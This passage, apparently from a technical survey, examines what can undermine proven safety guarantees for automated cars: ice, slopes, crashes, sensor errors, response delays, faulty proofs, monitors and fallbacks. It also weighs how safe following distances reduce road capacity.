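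The word "until" can also easily turn a safety rule into a requirement of progress. In the usual form of temporal logic, "the car waits until there is a gap" is true only if a gap eventually appears. A car that waited forever in constant traffic would make the statement false, although it had done nothing wrong. A weaker form of "until", which allows endless waiting, would express the driver's duty better.

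### Three vehicles and three pairs

The protocols above all rely on cooperation. Chen, Shih and Tomlin (2016), in *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming*, instead assume that the other vehicle may do the worst thing it can. They intended the method for drones, but it works for any vehicle with known limits on its motion.

Collision avoidance between two vehicles can be treated as a game in which one vehicle tries to stay out of a danger zone around the other, while the other tries to force it in. A computer works out all the relative positions and headings from which the second vehicle can force the first into the zone. These are similar to Fraichard's inevitable collision states, except that the other vehicle's motion is not known in advance. As long as the first vehicle starts outside this set and makes the best avoiding manoeuvre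 whenever it reaches the set's edge, it stays safe whatever the other does.

This is consistent with the example of the boxed-in car, because a car with a hostile neighbour one metre away is already inside the losing set, where the guarantee does not apply. Drones can stay outside that set by keeping far enough apart, but cars in neighbouring lanes are too close together to do so.

With three vehicles, a manoeuvre that avoids one may cause a collision with another. Solving the game for all three at once is impractical, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. Chen and colleagues instead keep the solutions for pairs and add a program that decides which vehicle avoids which. A vehicle can be guaranteed to avoid only one other at a time, but only one vehicle in each pair has to avoid the other. So vehicle 1 avoids vehicle 2, vehicle 2 avoids vehicle 3, and vehicle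 3 avoids vehicle 1, which covers all three pairs.

The program finds this assignment by maximising a sum of rewards. When all three vehicles are close together, it gives 36 points if vehicle 1 avoids 2, 25 if 2 avoids 3, and 16 if 3 avoids 1. The opposite assignments earn 9, 4 and 1 points, respectively. Within each pair, the responsibility for avoiding the other vehicle has to stay with the same vehicle, because the one without it may move into a position where it can no longer avoid the other.

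Chen and colleagues prove that the assignment keeps three vehicles safe if each starts outside the losing set for the vehicle it has to avoid. The guarantee doesn't cover larger groups, because they have more pairs of vehicles than avoiding manoeuvres. Four vehicles form six pairs but can carry out only four manoeuvres, and ten vehicles form 45 pairs. In simulations of larger groups, the program did better than letting each vehicle avoid its greatest threat. All the simulated vehicles also reached their goals, but there is no theorem about progress.

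### When one driver ignores the protocol

A safety theorem assumes that other drivers refrain from certain actions, such as cutting in, and a progress theorem also assumes that they move. One uncooperative driver can therefore disrupt progress more than safety. If someone parks in the only lane of a road, the cars behind can all stop without a collision, but they won't reach their destinations. The progress proof by Cai and colleagues starts with the car at the front, so in this case it fails for the whole queue.

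A polite driver can have the same effect. Suppose a human stops first at a junction with stop signs on every road, then waves an automated car through. Under the policy of Bozga and Sifakis, the automated car must wait for the driver who stopped first. The human waits for the automated car, so neither moves until the human gives up and goes first.

How much safety remains depends on which steps of the proof relied on the driver. The table gives one violation for each approach.

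| Approach | What one driver does | Protection that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Changes lanes without sending a request | Cars can still follow this driver safely if they allow for full braking at every step |
| Bozga and Sifakis | Speeds on the main road | Cars can still stop behind the car ahead, however hard it brakes |
| Schwammberger | Changes lanes without a claim | None for a car whose space the driver enters |
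| Chen and colleagues | Ignores the vehicle it should avoid | The other two of the three pairs stay safe |

In the earlier give-way example, a car may cross if the nearest vehicle on the main road is 97.5 metres away. If that vehicle travels at 20 m/s instead of the permitted 15, it arrives after 4.9 seconds, just before the crossing car has cleared the junction. The two may then collide even though the crossing car obeyed every rule.

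Under the free-space method, unlike the contract of Loos and colleagues, a car stays safe even if the car ahead crashes, provided that the crash does not push that car backwards.

Tokens have a different weakness, because they depend on honest reporting. A car that always reported a very high count would win every conflict. The others would give way and stay safe, but might never get a turn. If a human-driven car reports nothing, automated cars could treat it as having unlimited tokens and always let it go first, but a steady stream of such cars could then keep an automated car waiting for ever.

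A designer could combine two levels of guarantee, as Eberhart and colleagues did for pulling over to the hard shoulder. The cars would use the shared protocol while everyone nearby took part, and fall back on ordinary RSS when someone did not. The fallback would preserve the RSS guarantees but not the guarantee that the cars arrive. It would work only if the cars kept the full RSS distances while using the protocol, because a car that has just noticed an uncooperative driver may not have time to open a gap.

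## What can break a proven guarantee on a real road?

A proven guarantee applies to a real car only while the theorem's premises are true of that car and that road. The RSS theorem about following another car has premises about both cars' brakes and about the follower's response time, measurements and control program. Any of these premises can fail even when every driver cooperates and obeys the traffic rules.

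### Slopes, bends and ice

The number b_min stands for braking that the follower can always deliver, but on a real road this depends on grip. Koopman and colleagues start from a textbook law: friction can supply at most μ times the force with which the car presses on the road, where μ is the coefficient of friction. On a level road, the strongest possible braking is therefore μg, with g = 9.8 m/s². On a downhill slope of angle θ, the car presses on the road less and gravity pulls it forwards, which leaves

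g (μ cos θ − sin θ)

On a good surface with μ = 0.8, a 10% downhill gradient lowers the maximum braking deceleration from 7.8 to 6.8 m/s². On ice with μ = 0.1, it lowers the maximum from 1 m/s² to zero. The car would slide at a constant speed even with its brakes fully applied, and no following distance would be long enough.

A bend uses grip too, because the same tyres have to turn the car. The braking and turning forces combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle. If the tyres can supply 8 m/s² in total and the bend takes 5, only √(8² − 5²), or about 6.2 m/s², remains for braking. Worn tyres, wet discs or overheated brakes can reduce braking further.

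The leader's maximum braking, b_max, is just as uncertain. Most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g, but owners can fit better brakes and tyres, and the friction coefficient μ is above 1 for some materials. A 1 g limit therefore may not hold for every leader.

An engineer could enter the worst value for every parameter. Koopman and colleagues calculated the effect of doing this for two cars travelling at 25 m/s, with a response time of half a second and an a_max of 0.3 g.

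| Follower's guaranteed braking | Leader's hardest braking | Safe distance (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 g | 1 g | 40.5 |
| 0.6 g | No limit | 72.4 |
| 0.3 g | 1 g | 100.1 |
| 0.05 g (ice) | 1 g | 695.3 |
| 0.05 g (ice) | No limit | 727.2 |

The first distance corresponds to a time gap of 1.6 seconds and the fourth to 28 seconds. A car that always kept the 28-second gap would be safe on an icy road, but other drivers would hardly put up with it on a dry summer day.

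Grip can also change while the cars are braking. Koopman and colleagues describe a leader that brakes on a cleared track in the snow while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice. Suppose this happens in setting B from the earlier sections, where both cars travel at 30 m/s and the safe distance is 39.08 metres. If the follower crosses 20 metres of ice where it can brake at only 1 m/s² instead of 6, it needs almost 17 metres more to stop. It hits the stationary leader at about 14 m/s, although the gap was safe when the emergency began.

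Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the conditions in which a car may drive into many small regions, so that it doesn't have to plan for ice all year. One region might be a dry, fairly flat divided highway at 54 to 56 mph, and another a hill with patches of ice. Each region has its own braking limits, so the RSS formula gives a distance that is safe within that region. The car switches regions as conditions change, and it can switch early, for example before a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if no sensor has detected ice.

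This makes the uncertainty easier to manage but does not remove it. The theorem now holds if the car has picked the right region, but that is a matter of probability. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of choosing a region for future work.

### When the leader crashes

A leader that hits something stops much faster than b_max allows, so the car behind is no longer guaranteed to avoid a collision under the contract of Loos and colleagues. Koopman and colleagues give the example of a large boulder that suddenly falls onto the road. How far the crashes then spread depends on the gaps between the cars.

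Suppose a line of cars travels at 30 m/s in setting B, each 39.08 metres behind the one ahead, and the first car hits a boulder and stops instantly. Each following car reacts only to the car directly ahead, holds its speed for the half-second response time and then brakes at 6 m/s². A car that hits another also stops instantly.

| Position behind the first car | Room left for braking (metres) | Room needed (metres) | Speed at impact (m/s) |
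|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 75 | 25 |
| 2 | 48 | 75 | 18 |
| 3 | 72 | 75 | 6 |
| 4 | 96 | 75 | No impact |

Each car has 39 metres more room than the one ahead but loses 15 of them because it starts responding half a second later. The pile-up therefore ends at the fourth car, although the theorem no longer covers that car either. In setting A, where the gap is longer at 102.75 metres, only the first follower crashes.

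If a radio signal alerted all the cars to the crash at the same moment, the third follower would stop in time and the second would hit at 12 m/s instead of 18. The signal would not help the first follower, because it already reacts directly to the crash.

The guarantee can fail even if a collision only slows the leader. If a glancing blow cuts the leader's speed from 30 to 20 m/s and it then brakes at 8 m/s², it travels about 31 metres less before stopping than the follower allowed for. Only a gap as long as the follower's full stopping distance, about 95 metres in setting B, covers every such case.

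### Wrong measurements and missed objects

The controller has to put both cars' speeds into the distance formula and compare the result with a measured gap. In setting A, with both cars at 30 m/s, overestimating the leader's speed by 1 m/s makes the calculated distance 3.8 metres too short, and underestimating the following car's speed by the same amount makes it 8.9 metres too short.

If every error has a known maximum, engineers can use the worst values in the calculation and the theorem still holds. But random sensor noise has no strict maximum. Koopman and colleagues point out that there is a tiny probability that a whole series of readings could be wildly wrong. Taking more readings lowers that probability, but it also takes time, which the car may not have.

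Missing an object is worse than measuring it inaccurately. If the perception software does not report a stopped car, the controller measures the gap to whatever lies beyond it. It may then follow the distance rule and still hit the stopped car. The guarantee fails because it assumes that the controller has information about every road user that matters.

Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes one response, called a "perception contract". Researchers prove that the vehicle is safe as long as the uncertainty in a neural network's output stays within certain bounds. They then estimate statistically how well the network keeps to those bounds, so the guarantee for the whole vehicle is statistical even though part of the argument is a proof.

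### Late responses

The response time ρ includes sensing, computing and communication. The rate at which the safe distance grows with ρ is the derivative of the formula:

(1 + a_max/b_min)(v_r + a_max ρ)

In setting A, this is 48 metres for each second of delay, or 4.8 metres for a tenth of a second. In setting B, a tenth of a second amounts to about 4.1 metres.

Delay becomes less predictable if part of the computing happens outside the car. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, study a car that saves onboard computing power and energy by letting a nearby server plan its path over a radio link. They made a dummy object appear in front of a simulated car and timed the reaction over 500 runs. The response time was 0.319 seconds with the car's own planner and 0.450 seconds with the remote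 one.

Dehler and colleagues add a third state, "guarded", between safe and dangerous. The gap is then too short for the remote planner but long enough for the car to spend another 0.054 seconds switching back to its own planner. With the other values from setting B and both cars at 30 m/s, the rule works out as follows.

| Gap to the car ahead | State | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| More than 37.0 metres | Safe | Uses the remote planner |
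| 33.9 to 37.0 metres | Guarded | Still uses the remote planner but starts up its own at a low rate |
| Less than 33.9 metres | Dangerous | Switches to its own planner and makes the proper response |

Switching takes 0.096 seconds without preparation, and starting the local planner early almost halves that time. In eight drives on real roads, the car entered the guarded state and returned to safe seven times without needing to switch. Six times it went from guarded to dangerous with the fallback already prepared. Four times it went straight from safe to dangerous without warning.

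The theorem requires ρ to be the longest possible response time, but the two measured values are 99th percentiles, which about one response in a hundred exceeds. Dehler and colleagues argue that the 99th percentile is enough because the software runs about ten times a second, so a late cycle occurs about every ten seconds and the next one is probably on time. This pattern makes an accident unlikely, but it does not meet the theorem's requirement. They also note that dense traffic can increase delays, so late responses may be most common when an emergency is most likely. The switching time of 0.054 seconds is only an average.

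### Proofs that leave out the danger

A safety proof does not cover dangerous cases that its model leaves out, which can include the controller's own mistakes as well as the behaviour of other drivers. A hybrid program discards any run in which a test fails (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022, *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*). A misplaced test can therefore exclude runs in which the controller causes a crash.

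Suppose a car starts at 15 m/s, 100 metres from a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 5 m/s², but its faulty controller always accelerates at 2 m/s². The engineer wants to assume that obstacles never appear too close for the car to stop, so the model contains a test that the distance is at least the braking distance. But the test is inside the loop, so the model repeats it every second.

| Time (seconds) | Speed (m/s) | Distance to obstacle (metres) | Braking distance (metres) | Test |
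|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 100 | 22.5 | Passes |
| 1 | 17 | 84 | 28.9 | Passes |
| 2 | 19 | 66 | 36.1 | Passes |
| 3 | 21 | 46 | 44.1 | Passes |
| 4 | 23 | 24 | 52.9 | Fails |

After four seconds, the car is about one second from a crash, and the model discards the run. Every remaining run is free of collisions, so a proof assistant would accept the theorem, even though a real car could go on to hit the obstacle.

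Checking that at least one run survives would miss this error, because the run above survives for three seconds. A stronger check must show that the controller never causes an assumption about its surroundings to fail.

*On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) deals with two modelling errors that can make a faulty controller provably "safe". To prevent this, the loop invariant must both support the induction and ensure that the controller and the rest of the model interact as intended. Two theorems give conditions relating the invariant to the assumptions, and a model that meets these conditions cannot be proven safe if it contains either error.

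For the accelerating car, such a condition could require the assumption to hold in every state the invariant allows. The invariant would then have to keep the car at least its braking distance from the obstacle. A car that only accelerates cannot maintain that distance, so the proof would correctly fail.

In *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe*, Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues apply the conditions to a real-world example of a safety controller for automated driving. The conditions worked as intended on both faulty and correct versions of the controller, and also helped find a suitable invariant. However, the conditions cannot show whether the assumptions are realistic.

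### Software that does not follow the rule

A safety proof for a driving rule protects a car only if the car's software follows the rule. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, that used no knowledge of its internal workings. The paper does not claim that the system follows a proven distance rule, so the system's crashes do not contradict any theorem. But the crashes illustrate the kinds of software failure that a proof about a rule cannot detect.

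In one simulated test, the automated car drives straight through an intersection at 5 m/s while another car turns right in front of it. Liu and colleagues ran 72 versions of this scene three times each. Six of the 216 runs ended in a collision, and in those six the car never braked. To avoid the collisions, it would have needed to brake at 5.56 to 6.07 m/s², less than the 7.06 m/s² they assume is possible on a dry road. The software received the exact positions of other road users, so faulty sensors cannot explain the collisions.

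The six collisions came from only three versions of the scene. One version ended in a collision all three times. In the other two, the car sometimes braked and avoided the collision, although the starting conditions were almost identical. A tester who ran each version once could have missed some of these failures.

The premise about response time failed in another test. When a car turned left across its path, Autoware.Universe collided in 165 of 297 runs. In 63 of these, the other car began to turn when the automated car had almost reached the crossing point or just passed it. In the other 102, the automated car had more time, but it took 1.8 to 3.2 seconds to start braking in 79 runs and never braked in 23.

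By contrast, it had no collisions in 120 runs of following another car in a lane, and it kept time gaps of at least 5.5 seconds. So a system can do well at car-following, which the best-established theorems cover, and still fail at junctions. Overall, it passed 6 of 14 tests, and Liu and colleagues note that it may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's.

### Monitoring the premises

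Strauss and Mitsch write that after a safety proof, the remaining task is to detect, while driving, whether the proof applies. The ModelPlex method derives the necessary checks from the model in the proof. Prebet and colleagues explain it with their simplified car that chooses its velocity directly. The check compares the values before and after each decision. It passes if the controller has left the position unchanged, reset the clock and chosen a velocity that keeps the car clear of the wall until the next decision. The check does not depend on how the controller reached its decision, so the controller can be a neural network.

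A second kind of check compares the surroundings with the model. Suppose the leader in setting B brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed maximum of 8. The monitor can detect this from the leader's falling speed, but only after the hard braking has begun. In the first half-second, the leader's expected stopping point moves about 3.4 metres closer to the follower, and by the end of the stop it has moved 11.25 metres.

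The follower may still avoid a collision by braking harder than the guaranteed 6 m/s², as in the earlier example of the duty to evade, but only if the road surface allows it. If it doesn't, the monitor would correctly report that the proof no longer applies, but the car would still crash.

A monitor that uses the same sensors as the controller will miss the same objects. Its checks are also formulas about exact real numbers, which computers can only approximate, as *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* points out. A tool called VeriPhy addresses this by generating code whose arithmetic is proven correct.

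The model may also match reality too rarely for a check against it to be useful. Prebet and colleagues wanted to apply one of their safeguards only when the surroundings behaved as the model predicts. But their simulator differed so much from the model that this check would have switched the safeguard off most of the time, so they relaxed it to test only whether the current speeds and positions satisfied the invariant.

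### Switching to a verified fallback

A monitor needs a backup controller to switch to. Eberhart and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, called the simplex architecture. An advanced controller, which may be too complex to verify, does the normal driving. A simpler baseline controller carries out the proper response. A decision module switches to the baseline controller when the RSS condition is about to fail, and switches back once the condition holds again with some margin.

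Selvaraj and colleagues use a similar division. Their "nominal controller" requests an acceleration, and a "safety controller" checks the request and changes it if necessary. The nominal controller brakes gently for comfort, while the safety controller can use the full power of the brakes. Only the safety controller needs a proof, so engineers can replace the nominal controller without repeating the proof.

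The switch must happen while the fallback can still prevent a collision, so Dehler and colleagues add the switching time to the response time. The fallback also depends on the same tyres and brakes as normal driving, and usually the same sensors, so it could not save a car already sliding down an icy hill. It could in principle have prevented the six Autoware collisions in which the car never braked, because the positions were known and the brakes were strong enough.

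Engineers can also use several layers of fallbacks, as Eberhart and colleagues did for pulling over to the hard shoulder. But even the lowest layer depends on assumptions. If those fail too, the controller can still act to avoid a collision, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will succeed.

### Checking a neural controller

Prebet and colleagues tried these remedies on a neural network that learned to drive behind another car in a highway simulator. The network chose between braking, holding its speed and accelerating. The car ahead rarely braked hard in the simulator, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond.

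They then ran it 1,000 times behind a leader that made an emergency stop, always from a starting state that satisfied the invariant. The network crashed in 996 runs. With either of two safeguards, it crashed in none:

- A monitor checked each action and replaced an unsafe one with braking.
- A shield chose the action that the network rated highest among those that passed the check.

Neither safeguard makes the network itself safe. To test whether it could drive safely without them, Prebet and colleagues used a program that searches all possible inputs in the invariant for unsafe actions. It found almost 15,000 regions of inputs where the network chose an action the proof does not allow. Using examples from these regions, they produced 538 crashes in the ordinary simulation and 3,593 behind a leader making an emergency stop. Braking in time would have prevented all 538.

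A second network, trained with more emergency stops and more varied starting states, had no crashes in 1,000 test runs behind a braking leader, but the search still found 11,059 unsafe regions. Examples from these regions led to 4,852 crashes in the ordinary simulation and 8,713 behind a braking leader.

The search took 3.6 hours for the first network and 1.9 hours for the second. Search time grows exponentially with network size, so Prebet and colleagues limited the second network to two layers of 16 neurons each. A monitor or shield avoids this problem because it checks only the action the network chooses.

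In the simulator's original settings, the action labelled "brake" lowered a target speed instead of applying the brakes. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15 m/s. The theorem did not cover a car that behaved this way, so Prebet and colleagues changed the settings before training their own networks.

With the second network, 221 of the simulated crashes happened even when the car made an emergency stop, which the theorem rules out. The simulator moved the cars in small steps instead of continuously, and in the example Prebet and colleagues show, the crash disappeared when they made the steps smaller. They blame the simulator in this study but acknowledge that the model could be wrong in other cases.

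## How much road space and time does the guarantee cost?

The longer the gap each vehicle has to leave, the fewer vehicles a lane can carry. If all cars drive at the same speed v and keep the same gap, the number that pass a fixed point each second is

flow = v/(car length + gap)

In setting A from the earlier sections, the follower has a response time of one second and guarantees braking at 4 m/s². At 30 m/s it needs a gap of 102.75 metres, so a lane of 5-metre cars carries about 1,000 vehicles an hour. In setting B, the response time is half a second and the guaranteed braking is 6 m/s², so the gap is 39.08 metres and the lane carries about 2,450 vehicles an hour. The table also covers a leader that might stop instantly and the two-second rule for human drivers.

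| Rule | Gap at 30 m/s (metres) | Vehicles per hour at 30 m/s | Speed with the highest flow (m/s) | Vehicles per hour at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 102.75 | 1,000 | 10.2 | 1,300 |
| Setting A, leader may stop instantly | 159 | 660 | 7.2 | 1,090 |
| Setting B | 39.08 | 2,450 | 16 | 2,700 |
| Setting B, leader may stop instantly | 95.33 | 1,080 | 8 | 1,800 |
| Two-second gap | 60 | 1,660 | None | Approaches 1,800 |

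With a two-second gap, a lane carries more vehicles the faster they drive, but never quite 1,800 an hour. The RSS gap behaves differently because it contains a term that grows with the square of the speed. When both cars drive at speed v, the gap has the form αv² + βv + γ, where α = 1/(2b_min) − 1/(2b_max). The flow is highest at

v = √((car length + γ)/α)

In setting B, α is 1/48 and γ is 1/3, which gives 16 m/s. If the follower could guarantee the same braking as the leader, α would be zero and the peak would disappear.

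Drivers in setting A could therefore get more cars through a lane each hour by slowing to about 10 m/s, but a 10-kilometre journey would then take over 16 minutes instead of less than six. If 1,500 vehicles arrived each hour, a queue would grow by 200 vehicles an hour even at the best speed.

These figures are upper limits. A car that keeps exactly the safe distance has to brake whenever the car ahead slows even slightly, so a real controller would leave a little more space.

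The guarantee requires much more road space in bad weather. For 5-metre cars at 25 m/s, the distances that Koopman and colleagues calculated allow about 1,980 vehicles an hour with good brakes but only about 130 on ice.

### Soundness against usefulness

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe choosing the parameters as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. A higher b_max makes the model sounder, because fewer real leaders will brake harder than b_max. It also makes the car more defensive, and the researchers want to avoid driving so defensive that it confuses other drivers and blocks traffic.

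Strengthening the guarantee reduces traffic flow by an amount that depends on the other parameters. Raising b_max from 8 to 10 m/s² protects the follower from leaders with unusually good brakes, and adds 11.25 metres to the gap at 30 m/s in both settings. In setting A, flow falls by 9%, to about 910 vehicles an hour. In setting B, where the gap was already much shorter, it falls by 20%, to about 1,950.

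Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values. They expect the values to differ between automated and human-driven cars, because a computer usually responds faster and can brake more effectively than a typical driver. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for a software library of RSS rules, calls its values "only suggestions and open for discussion".

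### How close do people drive?

A rule that demands longer gaps than people leave would make an automated car stand out in traffic. In *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, Althoff and Lösch measured how often gaps were shorter than the safe distance in recordings of 2,442 vehicles on Lankershim Boulevard in Los Angeles and 6,101 on US Highway 101. They calculated each vehicle's safe distance twice, once with a human reaction delay of two seconds and once with a machine's delay of 0.3 seconds. The second calculation shows how often the gaps would be too short if automated cars drove exactly as these people did but reacted faster.

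| Situation | Assumed delay | Gap too short, Lankershim Boulevard | Gap too short, US 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following in a lane | 2 s | 51.6% | 61.0% |
| Following in a lane | 0.3 s | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Just after another vehicle moves in | 2 s | 48.3% | 78.6% |
| Just after another vehicle moves in | 0.3 s | 10.6% | 14.1% |

The percentages leave out gaps of more than five times the safe distance. Althoff and Lösch conclude that automated cars can keep a safe distance and still fit in well with existing traffic.

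This conclusion relies on the assumption that both cars brake equally hard, at 8 m/s². At equal speeds, the safe distance is then the speed multiplied by the delay, which is 9 metres at 30 m/s for the machine. If the follower could guarantee only 6 m/s², it would need almost 28 metres with the same delay, and at 4 m/s² it would need 65. In slow traffic, at 10 m/s, braking at 6 instead of 8 m/s² adds only 2 metres. So the recordings show that a quick response makes ordinary gaps much safer, but not that cars with weaker brakes could use those gaps on a fast motorway.

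Other studies give very different figures for how often people drive too close, largely because they use different rules. Assuming a reaction time of one second, *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found that drivers in a German recording were below the safe distance about 8% of the time. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) compared US recordings with a recommended gap of three seconds and found that drivers fell short of it by about 10% on average. A three-second gap would limit a lane at 30 m/s to about 1,140 vehicles an hour, so drivers who leave shorter gaps also let the lane carry more traffic.

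### When others move into the gap

A common objection to long gaps is that other drivers will fill them. The automated car then has to drop back to restore its distance, which opens a new gap for the next driver.

Althoff and Lösch found that in 24% of lane changes on Lankershim Boulevard and 29% on US 101, the gap a vehicle was about to enter was already too short by the two-second standard. Keeping an unsafe distance on purpose would therefore not reliably keep other vehicles out.

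The delay to the automated car is also small. Suppose it drives in setting A with the required gap of 102.75 metres, and a 5-metre car moves into the middle of the gap at the same speed, leaving about 49 metres between them. The automated car has to drop back 54 metres to restore the full distance, which delays it by 1.8 seconds. If this happened once a minute for half an hour, it would lose less than a minute in total.

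The loss of protection is more serious. If the automated car slows gently to 28 m/s, a gap of 85.25 metres is enough, but that gap takes about 18 seconds to open up. Until then, the car is too close for the guarantee to hold. With one such lane change a minute, it would spend almost a third of its journey without the guarantee. Braking harder would shorten this time, but Althoff and Lösch consider it unreasonable to brake fully just to restore the distance at once. They suggest slowing down as soon as the other car begins to move over.

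Human drivers deal with cut-ins in much the same way. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) reports that drivers in live-traffic experiments temporarily accepted short gaps to avoid a strong, abrupt reaction.

### Does traffic as a whole slow down?

Simulations have found that automated vehicles can either improve or worsen traffic flow. Althoff and Lösch cite studies in which they improved it, even when only a small share of vehicles were automated. In another study they cite, junctions handled less traffic when automated cars accelerated no harder than trains, for comfort. Wang, Li and Sifakis (2020), in *Safe and efficient collision avoidance control for autonomous vehicles*, cite a 2019 study of RSS by Zhao and colleagues, which found that simply implementing the rules produced undesirably long gaps and made traffic less efficient. These results are compatible because "automated"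 covers vehicles that keep gaps of anywhere from 9 to 100 metres.

Mobileye has argued that its rules can prevent crashes without impeding traffic. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) compare their approach with speed bumps and lower speed limits. They point out that reducing a limit from 50 to 30 km/h makes a journey take 66% longer. They propose instead that human-driven cars brake by themselves, gently and early, whenever their distance becomes unsafe.

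Existing emergency braking systems brake only when the time to collision at current speeds falls to one or two seconds, which can allow very short gaps. If a car travelling at 10 m/s follows one travelling at 9.99 m/s, a system with a two-second threshold does not brake until they are 2 centimetres apart. The proposed system would use an RSS distance instead.

To avoid jolting the driver, the system increases its braking at a limited rate. If braking builds up at j metres per second cubed until it reaches b_min, this takes T = b_min/j seconds. A car at speed v that does not stop in that time then needs a total distance of

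vT − jT³/6 + (v − jT²/2)²/(2b_min)

The safe distance is the follower's stopping distance minus the leader's braking distance. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, and the follower brakes at 6 m/s² (b_min) and the leader at 8 m/s² (b_max). If the follower takes one second to reach full braking, the safe distance is 33.5 metres. Taking three seconds makes the ride smoother but increases the distance to 61.5 metres, which reduces the number of vehicles a lane can carry from about 2,810 an hour to 1,620.

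The paper does not measure traffic flow. It argues that the system leaves careful drivers alone and intervenes only when someone gets too close. But with the three-second build-up, "too close" would mean a gap of less than about two seconds at this speed, and more than half of the gaps recorded in the study by Althoff and Lösch failed a similar standard. The system would therefore intervene often unless drivers changed their habits.

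The paper also estimates that the system would eliminate about 99% of front-to-rear crashes, assuming it fails in fewer than one in a hundred dangerous situations. Mobileye sells driver-assistance technology and would benefit if carmakers or regulators adopted the proposal, so the claim about traffic flow needs an independent test.

### Merging into dense traffic

The capacity figures above assume that nobody changes lanes. To enter a lane under RSS without making the situation dangerous, a car needs the safe distance both in front of it and behind it. At 30 m/s, this requires a gap between two cars of at least 210.5 metres in setting A and about 83 metres in setting B. If the cars in the lane all keep only the minimum distance, no gap is long enough for another car to enter until someone makes room.

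A lane therefore has to carry fewer vehicles than its maximum if others are to join it. Suppose vehicles travel at 30 m/s and are spread randomly along the lane. With 1,000 vehicles an hour, about 14% of gaps are long enough for another vehicle to join in setting A, and 44% in setting B. With 2,000 vehicles an hour, the figures fall to about 1.9% and 20%.

Human drivers do not always wait for such gaps. In the German and Chinese recordings of *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, about one in four lane changes left too little room for the car behind. The driver-assistance systems in *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* were no stricter than human drivers, and both sometimes started a lane change at a shorter distance than UN Regulation 171 requires.

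RSS allows a lane change that makes someone else slow down later. A stricter rule would let a car change lanes only if everyone else could continue undisturbed. Suppose a car at 25 m/s moves in 120 metres ahead of one travelling at 30 m/s. In setting A, that distance is just safe, so RSS permits the move. The stricter rule would forbid it, because the car behind would hit the one in front after 24 seconds if it never slowed down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the stricter rule because they think most societies would find it over-cautious and a car that followed it would block traffic.

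A car that plans for everything its neighbours could do may have no permitted move. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the "freezing robot" problem. They studied robots in crowds, where a planner may reject every path forward once enough people are nearby, so the robot stops. People get through the same crowd because they make room for one another. Unlike deadlock, freezing can leave one cautious vehicle stuck even if everyone around it keeps moving.

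In *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control*, Börve, Murgovski and Laine (2025) study a case where stopping would be a poor solution. An automated lorry has to change lanes in dense traffic to reach its exit, but another lorry is beside it. Whether the other driver yields depends partly on what the automated lorry does. A plan that has to work for every decision the driver might make may rule out a lane change that would almost always succeed.

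They therefore let the planner accept a small risk. The constraint is

P(distance ≥ safety margin) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the highest acceptable probability of getting too close. Suppose the other driver yields 95% of the time. A planner that must cover every possibility cannot rely on this, but one with ε = 0.05 can. If the lorry made ten such lane changes a day, another driver would refuse to yield about once every two days. The lorry would then have to find a new plan or depend on the other driver to brake.

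It also matters whether the probability limit applies to each time step or to the whole manoeuvre, a distinction Börve and colleagues make. A 1% risk in each of 20 independent steps gives an 18% risk for the manoeuvre. They note that earlier work has rarely examined this choice thoroughly.

### Faster response, stronger brakes or a swerve

The most direct way to save space is to make the car brake harder and respond faster. In setting A, raising b_min from 4 to 6 m/s² increases the flow at 30 m/s from about 1,000 to 1,660 vehicles an hour. Halving the response time alone increases it to 1,280. Making both changes gives setting B, with a flow of 2,450 vehicles an hour.

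A car with a higher b_min has to brake harder whenever a situation becomes dangerous, including when its sensors report an obstacle that is not there. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that makers of emergency braking systems already face this problem. Sudden hard braking can cause a rear-end collision, so the makers tune their systems to produce very few false alarms, which makes the systems miss more real obstacles. A shorter response time makes this trade-off harder because it leaves less time to confirm what the sensors detected. The car must also be able to achieve the higher b_min on any road it uses.

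Another possibility is to count steering as well as braking. In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the RSS distances "intentionally conservative", because these distances class many situations as unsafe even though a collision is still physically avoidable. They wanted to generate difficult but solvable tests for automated cars, so they needed a limit closer to what physics allows. They assume that cars respond instantly and brake as hard as possible. If braking is not enough, they calculate how far the car could move sideways before the collision.

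Suppose a car has to move 2 metres sideways to clear a stationary obstacle and can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s². The move takes √(2 × 2/5), or about 0.9 seconds. At 30 m/s, the car covers 27 metres in that time, whereas braking to a stop at 8 m/s² takes 56 metres. At 10 m/s, swerving takes 9 metres and braking takes 6. With these values, swerving needs less distance than braking at speeds above about 14 m/s.

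Swerving reduces the required gap even more when the leader is moving. With the response time and acceleration of setting B, a car at 30 m/s would need a gap of about 9 metres to swerve around a leader braking at 8 m/s², compared with the usual 39. But after moving 2 metres sideways, it would have a sideways speed of 4.5 m/s and would need another 2 metres to straighten out. The manoeuvre would take 4 metres of road width, more than a typical lane.

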